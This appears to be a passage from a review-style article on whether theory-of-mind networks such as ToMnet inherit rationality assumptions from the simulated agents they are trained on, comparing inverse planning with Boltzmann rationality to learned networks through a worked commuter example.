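# Rationality assumptions in theory-of-mind networks trained on simulated agents

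## Inferring minds from behaviour, with and without a model of the planner

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, preferences and beliefs to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then used it to describe what children learn in their first years, above all that other people can hold false beliefs. Computer scientists have since tried to give machines the same ability, because a machine that works alongside people has to infer goals that they seldom state.

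There are two main ways to build a machine that infers mental states from behaviour. A programmer can write a planner, a process that turns an agent's goals and beliefs into actions, and then search for the goals and beliefs that would have led this planner to the observed actions. Or the programmer can train a neural network on many examples of behaviour and let it learn the regularities. A hand-written planner needs a rule for how agents choose, usually that they choose well or nearly so, while a trained network has no such rule in its code.

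A commuter walks to the same café every morning by a long road, even though a shorter one opened last month. The commuter may know about the new road and want to save time, but still take the old way out of habit. Or the commuter may not know about the new road, or may prefer the long one for its trees. All three explanations fit every walk so far, and only a change can distinguish them. If a neighbour mentions the short road, a commuter who didn't know about it will probably switch, one who likes the trees will not, and one acting from habit may keep taking the long way. Anyone who wants to help needs to know which explanation is right, because a shorter route would not help a commuter who prefers the trees.

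### An agent in a small world

Much of the research reduces problems like this one to a gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. The state is everything that matters about the situation, including where the agent stands, where the walls and objects are, and which roads are open. The actions are typically up, down, left, right and stay. Rewards are numbers that represent what the agent wants, so reaching the café might add 10 while each square walked subtracts 1. An agent that cannot see the whole map also has beliefs, which are probabilities over the possible states of the world. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. Researchers call this setup a partially observable Markov decision process.

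The observer usually sees the states and actions, but the rewards and beliefs are hidden. Many different combinations of rewards and beliefs produce the same path, as in the commuter example.

### Running a planner backwards

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would lead a specified planner to the observed actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) bases this method on a principle of rationality described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. The principle predicts what someone with known desires will do, and inverse planning applies it in reverse to infer desires from actions.

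The reverse direction goes step by step. The observer lists candidate explanations, each a combination of goals and beliefs. For each candidate, the planner works out how good every available action would be for such an agent. The symbol for this value is Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on sensibly from there. Then the observer converts values into probabilities:

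P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The denominator sums over all available actions a′ only to make the probabilities add up to one, so the formula is often shortened to P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)). This rule is called Boltzmann rationality, or softmax choice. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, give a practical reason for the exponential, which is that it keeps probabilities from being negative even when values are. In their example, Ali picks a bar after work with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance), and a friend who runs into Ali there can infer where Ali probably works.

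The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0, it chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. In between, the agent usually chooses a good action, and it picks slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones.

To apply the formula to the commuter, suppose coffee is worth 10 and the effort of travel subtracts 6 on the long road and 4 on the short one, giving the roads values of 4 and 6. With β = 1, a commuter who knows both roads and cares only about coffee and effort takes the long one with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. With β = 3, the probability falls to about 0.0025. A commuter who has never heard of the short road always takes the long one. If a commuter knows both roads but also loves trees, and the trees add 4 to the long road's value, the probability of taking it at β = 1 is about 0.88.

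The last step is Bayes' rule, which Baker and colleagues write for goals as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

After an observer sees some behaviour, the probability of an explanation is proportional to how probable it was beforehand multiplied by how probable it made that behaviour. Suppose the observer initially considers three kinds of commuter equally likely and treats each morning's choice as independent of the others.

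| Explanation | Chance of the long road each morning | Observer's belief after one morning | After five mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the short road | 1.00 | 50% | 65% |
| Likes the long road | 0.88 | 44% | 35% |
| Knows both, wants only coffee and little walking | 0.12 | 6% | 0.002% |

The table has no separate row for habit. A habitual commuter knows both roads and would prefer less walking, so they fit only the bottom row, which the five mornings have nearly ruled out. Even an observer who began 90% sure of the bottom row would end up giving it a probability of about 0.03%. The observer will confidently but wrongly attribute the commuter's choice to ignorance or a fondness for trees.

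The error also affects prediction. Inverse planning forecasts future actions by averaging over the remaining explanations, each weighted by its probability. Once someone tells the commuter about the short road, this observer expects a switch with a probability of about 62%. The habitual commuter keeps taking the long road. Lowering β makes that choice less surprising, but only by treating each morning's choice as more random, which poorly describes someone who makes the same mistake every day.

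These problems come from the explanations the modeller supplies, not from Bayes' rule, which can only weigh those explanations. A modeller could add an agent that repeats old routes without planning. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) object that the leading accounts of mind-reading leave this agent out, because they hold that people assume others are rational actors, although much human action comes from a history of reinforcement and involves no planning. Ordinary observers may do better than these accounts allow. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* cites work suggesting that people notice when someone is following a script or habit, which is more like using a look-up table than planning.

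Baker and colleagues did extend their own list. Each extension explains a detour by giving the agent a more complicated goal, while the planner stays approximately rational. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. The simplest version of the model gives her one fixed destination, so it can explain the turn only as noise (a low β). A richer version allows her to change her mind about where she is going, and another allows an errand on the way, such as posting a letter. When 16 people watched dots move through mazes and rated which goal each dot was heading for, the version with changeable goals matched their ratings best. In a later experiment that showed several paths to the same end, the version with errands matched best.

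An agent's beliefs can explain a detour just as well. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people a student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. This route makes no sense if the student wanted Korean food all along. People inferred that the student wanted Mexican food and wrongly expected to find it round the corner, and the paper's model produced the same inference. Baker and colleagues state that such inferences tacitly treat the student as approximately rational.

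These experiments test whether the model matches people's judgements about agents, not whether the agents are rational. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum allow that human action may be irrational in many situations, and that people's model of one another may be simpler than the truth. That is fine for a psychologist studying how people read minds, but it is a problem for a machine meant to infer what an actual commuter wants.

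### Learning from examples instead

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, the original theory-of-mind network, which is a neural network that learns from examples of behaviour to predict what agents will do or what mental states they have. The paper describes earlier work as relying on hand-crafted models of agents as "noisy-rational planners", and it includes Bayesian theory of mind, game theory and inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, under that description. ToMnet was designed to learn both the models of agents and the way to draw inferences from them, using only examples.

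ToMnet has three parts, trained together.

The character net takes in records of what one agent did in past episodes. It processes each episode separately and adds up the results to get a short list of numbers called the character embedding. For the commuter, the input would be the walks from earlier mornings.

The mental state net takes in the character embedding and the current episode so far, and outputs another list of numbers meant to capture the agent's current state of mind. These numbers would reflect that the commuter has just passed the turning for the short road.

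The prediction net takes both lists and the current state of the world as input. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will end up at each object on the map, and a forecast of which squares the agent will occupy, weighted towards the near future. The design doesn't label any of the numbers as goals or beliefs, and it has no formula connecting value to action.

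In each training episode, the network receives some past behaviour of an unlabelled agent and predicts what that agent will do in a new gridworld. Training adjusts the weights of all three parts to reduce the prediction errors. The network never receives the agent's rewards, policy or identity, and it is tested on agents that were not used in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as meta-learning, because the network is trained to learn about new agents quickly. They compare the weights, which capture what the training agents have in common, to a Bayesian prior, and the character embedding, which captures what is particular to the current agent, to a posterior.

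The ToMnet paper claims that the network can model a range of different agents "whilst making few assumptions" about how they reach decisions. It states that the agents' policies need not be optimal for their tasks, and that agents may have systematic biases the observer has to allow for. The training agents ranged from ones that moved at random to planners and trained game-players. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticise frameworks based on rational choice for not properly accounting for limits of information, thought and time. They report that some researchers believe networks that map behaviour directly to mental states implicitly capture human irrationality, but the passage cites no test of this belief. They also relay a criticism from the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger about how much data learning from scratch requires. ToMnet needed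 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, he notes, and an infant learning that way would need some 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

Such a network could easily predict the commuter's route tomorrow morning. Five walks along the long road are good evidence for another, and the network doesn't need to distinguish between habit, ignorance of the short road and a liking for trees to predict it. Attribution, the assigning of a goal, preference or belief, is a separate task. To get explicit statements about beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train their simulated agents to report where they thought the objects were, and then train ToMnet to predict those reports. They concede that such reports would be much harder to get from real people. Even prediction becomes difficult on the day the commuter hears about the short road, because past mornings are no longer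 enough to determine the route. The network then has to rely on how its training agents behaved when they learned of a better route.

### Planners that language models help to write

Researchers continued to use inverse planning after ToMnet. Critics had objected that people had to write out every map, goal and possible belief by hand, but since about 2025 researchers have been using language models to do this.

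Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have a language model read a description of a situation and write a small formal world, together with the goals and beliefs an agent in it might have. A conventional inverse planner then does the inference, using the Boltzmann formula for how agents choose actions. They explicitly assume that agents hold beliefs consistent with what they observe and act efficiently to get what they want. On food-truck scenes and several maze games, the system's ratings tracked human judgements more closely than those of much larger models answering directly. Results were significantly worse when the language model wrote the same formal world but also guessed the answer itself, without the planner.

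*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model for more of the inference. The model both proposes the hypotheses and estimates how likely each action would be under each one, and the system then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates. In one test, an agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed and turns back. The system assigned 48.4% probability to the correct ranking, Japanese food first and Chinese second, while the same language model assigned it 1.2% when asked directly. In another case, the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway. No firm ranking explains this behaviour, and the system assigned 41.8% of the probability to three explanations: that the agent chooses at random, that it decides according to its plans after lunch, or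 that it takes whatever is convenient.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further still and lets the language model decide which mental states to include. It also states that inverse planning assumes a rational agent. In both systems, though, a language model estimates the probability of an action instead of a planner calculating it, so the probabilities may not match the stated assumption of rationality.

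Researchers can also keep the assumption of a rational planner and add to the factors it weighs. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people try to avoid social discomfort as well as physical effort. It gives the example of a crowded conference hall, where the shortest way to the water may mean squeezing past strangers, so a longer way is the better choice. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the extended model captured what readers inferred about the characters in everyday stories. The model could also account for the commuter's choice of the long road by supposing that the short one is crowded. That may well be true, but someone who wants to treat the choice as rational can nearly always find an explanation of this kind.

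*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies the same Boltzmann policy to the moves of language models to estimate how much the models value each state they could reach.

These systems all make their rationality assumption explicit, but a trained network can instead absorb one from the simulated agents in its training data. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to infer the desires, beliefs and destinations of simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places. The network contains no Boltzmann formula, but the pedestrians follow noisy, nearly shortest paths to their destinations. The paper lists this approximate rationality among its assumptions, since strongly irrational routes would cut the link between where a walker goes and what the walker wants. It also tests an inverse planner whose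 Boltzmann formula fitted the way the simulator was built to move pedestrians, so the planner's assumption about them was true in this world. With half the route visible, the network identified 36.3% of destinations correctly and the planner 34.8%. With the whole route visible, the planner reached 93.1% and the network 55.6%.

A network can have no built-in rule about rational choice even though every simulated agent it was trained on follows one. Does such a network make few assumptions about how agents decide, or has it learned to assume rationality from those agents?

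## What counts as a rationality assumption, and how to tell whether a network has one

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write a planner as a function D that takes a world w and a reward function r and returns a policy π = D(w, r). If D could be any function, an agent that loves coffee could go to the cinema as easily as to the café. A rationality assumption favors planners under which agents tend to do what serves their goals, given their beliefs. It can exclude all other planners or treat them as unlikely. Some restrictions on planners have nothing to do with rationality, such as the assumption that people repeat yesterday's route whether or not it serves them.

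Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the closely related causal entropy maximisation as the restrictions researchers use most. They consider all three far too simple to describe people.

### Standards of rationality that come apart

An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs, while a Boltzmann-rational agent is only more likely to take better actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives Boltzmann rationality from the idea that people settle for a good enough result. If a person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount ε, many patterns of choice could produce that shortfall. The most random of them follows the Boltzmann formula, with a β that falls as ε grows, and choosing it avoids adding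 further assumptions.

Efficient movement means taking the route that minimizes some quantity, usually distance. Rational belief updating means changing one's beliefs in line with the evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* article sets out two basic conditions for consistent preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, does not prefer A to C. An agent who violates transitivity might swap A for B and B for C, then pay to swap C for A, and end up with the original option and less money.

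Four commuters on their way to the café show how an agent can meet one standard and fail another.

| Commuter | Best action given beliefs | Boltzmann | Shortest route | Consistent choices | Belief updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the trees on the long road | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has heard about the short road but refuses to believe in it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wants less walking but takes the long road from habit | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
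| Wants less walking but strays onto the long road one morning in eight | No | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |

A short route can also come from bad judgement. Shah and colleagues simulated an overconfident agent that takes the shortest path beside a large penalty area because it underestimates its chance of slipping in. They also simulated agents whose preferences change over time, like a person who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. One version foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it.

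The habitual commuter passes the consistency test because consistency is a weak requirement. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the work that followed from a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. A shopper's purchases fit the maximisation of some increasing utility function exactly when they contain no cycles of the kind that transitivity forbids. If the utility function can take any form, any purchases fit, because the shopper could be indifferent between everything. Consistency is also weak evidence of how an agent reaches its choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that language models' decisions are consistent with utility maximisation, but that the models use different mechanisms from people.

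Even habit can count as rational. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes resource rationality, a standard that judges how an agent decides and takes into account the effort of thinking. If comparing the two roads every morning took more effort than the short one saved, sticking to the long road would meet this standard. Anyone who claims that a network assumes rationality therefore has to say which standard they mean.

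### Having a goal and being good at a task

An agent can pursue a goal badly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) cover every level of competence because they don't want to assume that only optimal agents have goals. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, and its score measures how much better its moves are predicted by a Boltzmann model with the best-fitting β than by random guessing. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves depend on the cheese just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues note that this score could be made negative instead.

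Competence is also distinct from goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities, counting random behaviour as zero. In one task, an agent measures blocks with a noisy instrument and builds the tallest tower it can. An agent that is bad at measuring may build a low tower and still get the maximum score for goal-directedness. Several language models from 2024 and 2025 fell short on goal-directedness instead. They could estimate a block's height well but often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

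Rabinowitz and colleagues describe some of the game-playing agents that ToMnet was trained on as competent but not optimal. Knowing that these agents were competent is not enough to determine which standards of rationality they met.

### Two meanings of "model-free"

Calling a theory-of-mind network "model-free" can mean either that it has no built-in planner or that it has no expectations about how agents plan. An expectation here is a pattern in the probabilities the network outputs, and a network can have strong expectations without a built-in planner.

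Ho and Griffiths write that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained networks "with no prior conception of theory of mind or rationality". That is true of ToMnet before training, but in one experiment it acquired what Rabinowitz and colleagues call a "strong prior" from training on agents that planned optimally for their own rewards. When they then gave it a new agent with no record of past behaviour, it predicted that the agent would move out of corners and would go for an object if that was the only one within reach.

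Language models provide another example. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in each of 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value. For people's actual choices, the correlation was only 0.48. Nobody had written an expected-value rule into the model. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

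### Where an assumption can enter

In inverse planning, the rationality assumption is in the formula for the probability of each action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, uses the same formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the formula treats people's departures from their real preferences as uniform random noise, with no systematic bias.

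A network's architecture can also favour rational agents. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, whose layers approximate a standard method for computing optimal plans. Training adjusts what the layers compute, but their structure already suits modelling an agent that weighs future rewards.

A rationality assumption can also enter a network through the behaviour it is trained on. Shah and colleagues wanted their network to start from the assumption that people are close to optimal, so they first trained it on 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent.

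Training labels can also contain a rationality assumption. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions in a cooking game, such as picking up an onion. The game environment labels each intention from a fixed list. If it bases the label on what the cook does next, a cook who picks up an onion by mistake gets the same label as one who meant to. ToMnet's belief labels were the training agents' own reports, and those agents made good use of what they had seen.

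Finally, the way a test is scored can hide a rationality assumption. Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. People, too, tend to interpret others as more rational than they are, so a test that uses human judgements as the correct answers would reward a network for making the same mistake.

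### Three tests

Since an assumption can enter in so many ways, inspecting a network's code is not enough. Three tests examine its outputs instead.

The default test measures what the network predicts for an agent it has never seen. The tester shows it a map with both roads and a commuter with no earlier walks. A network that gives the short road a probability of 90% has a default in favour of efficiency, while one that gives each road 50% does not. The tester should then change the map so that the other road is shorter, because the network may have learned a simpler rule, such as that agents usually go straight ahead. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, warn about such shortcuts. In one experiment they discuss, an agent learned to avoid food that a dominant agent could see. It may have worked out what the other agent saw, but a rule about that agent's position and orientation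 would have been enough. Flooding the short road would show whether the network expects agents to choose sensibly or only to prefer short paths.

The revision test measures how much contrary behaviour it takes to change the default. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A for four days although route B is shorter. If the rewards are known and fixed, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies, p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Always taking route A starts out less probable than always taking route B, but becomes the better prediction after four days of route A.

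Suppose an observer is initially 95% sure that the commuter wants only coffee and little walking and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. It assigns the other 5% to the possibility that the commuter always takes the long road from habit. After seeing the commuter take the long road on two mornings, it predicts the long road for the third. If it initially gives habit a probability of one in a thousand, it needs four mornings to make that prediction. If it gives habit zero probability and cannot change its view of the commuter's goal, it never predicts the long road, however many mornings it sees.

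A network that revises its predictions quickly may still have a rationality assumption. Given one long trip by an agent to a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for that object from anywhere on a new map. All the agents in that experiment planned optimally, so a long trip was good evidence of a strong preference. A network with this training could change its prediction about the habitual commuter just as quickly by treating the long walk as evidence that the commuter loves trees.

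The attribution test therefore checks which goal or belief the network assigns to an agent that errs systematically. The tester has to know the right answer, so they usually simulate the agent or give a person a goal. A network fails if it attributes the habitual commuter's walks to ignorance or a love of trees, even if it predicts every walk correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar case, in which a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

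Shah and colleagues trained a planner and inferred rewards together, with and without a first stage of training on optimal agents. The first stage lowered the network's accuracy at predicting an optimal agent's moves on new maps from 72.4% to 63.6%, but it improved attribution. Across all their simulated agents, plans based on the inferred rewards earned an average of 86.4% of the available reward with the first stage and 2.6% without it. Whether attribution is possible without any rationality assumption is a separate question.

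### The inheritance argument

The claim that networks inherit a rationality assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training agents are rational or nearly so.
2. The network takes its expectations about agents from them.
3. People depart from rationality in ways that those agents do not.
4. So the network misreads people.

The argument works only if "rational" means the same thing throughout. Ho and Griffiths describe how, from the 1970s on, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's decisions violate the axioms of rational choice. But inconsistent choices between gambles would not show that a network trained on efficient walkers misreads people's routes. The third premise requires errors that affect people's routes, such as those caused by habit or short-sighted planning. Adding noise to the training agents may not produce these errors. *The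 Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting β to biased behaviour helped but could not always capture the bias.

Even if all three premises hold, the misreading may be small. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of a person led to only small errors in the inferred rewards, including with real human demonstrations. But *Human irrationality* found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage to inferred rewards than the irrational behaviour itself, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, by one measure, inference with the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other error in the model. These papers all study methods with an explicit model of the planner, so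 how much a theory-of-mind network misreads people still has to be measured.

An expectation learned from data can still be an assumption. If a network is trained on thousands of couriers who take the shortest road, the data support its expectation that couriers do so. The same expectation becomes an assumption when someone applies the network to commuters, who were not in the data. Simulated agents provide even weaker evidence, because a programmer chose the planner and the network merely recovered that choice. Human data do not guarantee a true finding either. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may get their mistaken picture of people partly from books and articles whose editors have removed the errors.

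The objection is right that evidence can correct a learned expectation. Whether it does so for a particular network is an empirical matter.

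## Which simulated agents produce the training behaviour

The first premise of the inheritance argument is that the training agents are rational or nearly so. Anyone can check this without examining the theory-of-mind network, because whoever simulates an agent has to specify how it chooses its actions. They might use a list of probabilities, a planning algorithm, a script or another neural network that has learned to play a game. Each method limits which mistakes the agent can make.

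### ToMnet's training agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate networks on random agents, planning agents and agents that had learned from rewards. All the agents moved around 11-by-11 grids with four objects to reach and a few randomly placed walls.

Each random agent had five fixed probabilities, one per action, and used them on every square of every map. In some groups an agent might go left nearly every time, while in others the agents spread their moves more evenly. An agent that always goes left resembles a habitual commuter in that its moves don't depend on what lies ahead. But the commuter also wants coffee and a shorter walk, whereas the random agent has no rewards and therefore no goal it could fail to reach.

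The planning agents could see the whole map, and they chose their moves by value iteration, a standard method for computing the best action in every situation. The algorithm first gives every square a value of zero. It then goes through the map and replaces each square's value with the best total available from there, which is the reward for one move plus the current value of the square that the move leads to:

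V(s) ← max_a [R(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a on square s, and s′ is the next square. Many versions discount later rewards, but Rabinowitz and colleagues counted them in full. The algorithm repeats the process until the values stop changing, and the agent then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an object is worth 1 and each move subtracts 0.01. The first pass gives the squares next to the object a value of 0.99, and the second gives the squares two moves away a value of 0.98. After twelve passes, a square twelve moves away has a value of 0.88.

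In ToMnet's maps, each move reduced an agent's reward by 0.01 and walking into a wall reduced it by 0.05, so an optimal agent never walked into one. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the four objects, with nearly all the value on one of them, and reaching any object ended the episode. When several moves were equally good, the agent picked one at random, which made its path less predictable but no worse. These agents always acted optimally for their own rewards.

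In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for 20% of the planning agents, and called these agents greedy. Suppose an agent's preferred object, worth 1, is twelve moves away, and an object worth nothing is three moves away. At the ordinary penalty, the preferred object yields 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 and the near one yields −0.03. At the high penalty, the preferred object yields 1 − 6 = −5 and the near one −1.5. The greedy agent therefore takes the near object, which ends the episode with the smallest penalty. It would walk one extra square to reach its preferred object, but not three. Its planner has compared all the routes and found the best one given the high penalty, although an observer could easily mistake the agent for a short-sighted one.

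The remaining agents used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network is adjusted to increase the rewards its actions receive. They received 1 for reaching a marked square and another 1 for then reaching their preferred object, and lost 0.005 for each move. Some were blind and perceived only their last action and reward. Others saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around them but had no memory, and others had both a window and a memory.

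The blind agents kept going until they hit a wall and then turned. The memoryless agents took objects as they came across them and followed walls, some by the left-hand rule and some by the right-hand rule. Rabinowitz and colleagues discovered this split when they looked at how ToMnet grouped the agents. Wall-following is the closest thing to a habit among the agents with goals, because an agent that keeps to the left isn't looking for anything there. Still, it is a reasonable way for an agent without memory to explore a maze.

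Rabinowitz and colleagues call the agents with both sight and memory competent but not optimal. When an agent reached the marked square, the other objects sometimes swapped places, and in one example the agent's favourite landed directly above it. The agent barely changed its next move and turned back only a step later. Agents with wide views were often slow in this way, perhaps because the object would stay in sight for several steps. The delay is a systematic error, since it recurs in the same kind of situation, but stepping away and back lowers the reward by only about 0.01 out of a possible 2, so the training signal against it was weak.

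Agents that made larger errors were less likely to be used to train ToMnet, because Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 33 networks from different random starting points for each type of agent and kept the 20 that earned the most reward. They then created new preferences by swapping the object types in a network's input, so that an agent trained to seek the blue object behaved like one that sought the pink object. The 120 agents in one training set came from 30 networks, each given four possible favourite objects.

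Only the random agents are clear counterexamples to the premise. Blindness limits what an agent knows, but an agent can choose well with very little knowledge, just as a commuter who has never heard of the short road can choose well among the roads she knows. Lack of memory is a borderline case, because an agent that forgets a wall it has just passed does not update its beliefs rationally, even if it reacts sensibly to what it can see. The random agents matter less than they seem to, because no ToMnet learned from both random and goal-directed agents.

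### Agents in later systems

Some later researchers kept much of this design. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, a 2020 cognitive model that predicts behaviour from stored experiences instead of a neural network like ToMnet's. Its maps are the same size and contain the same four objects, and its agents either act at random or learn by reinforcement to reach the most valuable object. ToMnet+, also from 2020, is a neural network that predicts agents' social preferences.

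Other researchers scripted the agents' behaviour. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, introduced Trait-ToM, a network in which an agent's past behaviour sets some of the weights that predict its next move. They contrast their approach with Bayesian theory of mind, which assumes bounded rationality, and write that their system "makes minimal assumptions about the underlying mental structure" of other agents.

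Trait-ToM learned from agents that each wanted to pick up a key of their favourite colour and take it to the matching door. Each agent had beliefs about where every object was, remembered every square it had visited and corrected its beliefs when it saw that they were wrong. At each step, its intention was to find something, go to it or pick it up. The 32 types of agent combined four favourite colours, four sizes of view and two ways of searching. Half of the types searched by guessing where an object might be, going to look and guessing again if necessary, and the other half by walking at random.

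The random searchers depart from good planning because they remember where they have been but make no use of it. But the randomness affects only the search and never hides the agent's goal. In the experiment that mixed all 32 types, Trait-ToM predicted 41% of the random searchers' actions and 61% of the other agents'. Its intention predictions, however, were 91% correct for the random searchers and 82% correct for the others. Wandering is probably a clear sign that an agent is still searching.

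#### Cooks with unusual rewards

Several recent systems use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. The cooks usually learn by reinforcement, so they are at least trying to maximise their reward. Researchers vary what the cooks are rewarded for so that they don't all behave alike.

Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025), in *ToMCAT*, combined a version of ToMnet with a second network that plans for a whole team. They trained cooks on seven sets of rewards. The Cook earns 5 for putting an onion in a pot and loses 5 for picking up a dish, while the Server's rewards favour dishes and deliveries. The Follower loses points for every step of distance from its partner and earns nothing for soup. It may block its partner's way, which looks like bad cooking but is what its rewards encourage. The Random cook has a weight of zero on everything, so it has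 nothing to optimise and is the only one of the seven that is a real counterexample to the rationality assumption.

The researchers trained each pair of different profiles together, making 21 teams, and recorded 1,000 games per team. They added some randomness to the cooks' choices. The network then had to predict a partner's next action and whether each of that partner's reward weights was positive, negative or zero.

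These cooks worked well only with partners they had trained with. Teams that had trained together earned an average of 42 points per game, or about two soups. When Sequeira and colleagues paired cooks regardless of who had trained together, the average fell to about 10. The network was trained only on the familiar pairings, which showed the cooks at their best. The researchers suggest that random pairings would better show how teams can behave.

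*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* takes a similar approach. Its simulated cooks learned in pairs, with a shared reward of 20 for each soup and randomly chosen extra rewards for each cook. The paper presents such extra rewards as a way to model implicit biases, but "bias" is a questionable word for their effect. A cook that fetches too many plates for a bonus is successfully pursuing a goal, whereas one that did so by mistake would get no bonus and would have served more soup without the detour. Nearly every peculiarity in this kind of training population therefore reflects a preference rather than a mistake.

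The same paper mentions saving copies of the cooks at the start, middle and end of training as another way to vary them. The early copies would make many real errors, but these would be beginners' errors. The paper used the extra rewards instead.

#### Pedestrians with preferences

The simulated pedestrians of Doering and colleagues are less strictly rational than the planners in ToMnet's maps. For each trip, the simulator draws an activity, such as getting food or studying, and then a place for it from those the pedestrian believes to be open. A pedestrian who puts 60% of their preference for food on one restaurant will go there on about 60% of food trips if they think every restaurant is open, whereas an agent that always chose its favourite would go there every time. Distance doesn't affect the choice of place either, so a pedestrian may walk past a good restaurant to reach one they like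 slightly less.

The simulator restricts the choice of route much more than the choice of destination. Once it has picked a destination, it draws the route from a short list of the shortest paths, with shorter ones more likely. All 24 places are open, but some pedestrians believe that three to five of them have closed, and these beliefs don't change during the trip. The simulated pedestrians therefore vary in their routes and can hold false beliefs, but none of them repeats an old route because it is familiar.

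#### Agents without goals

A few networks learn from agents that have nothing to plan for. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained a small language model only on short stories based on the Sally-Anne test. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look. In the stories, several characters leave a room one after another, and each either keeps an object where it is or puts it in a random container on the way out.

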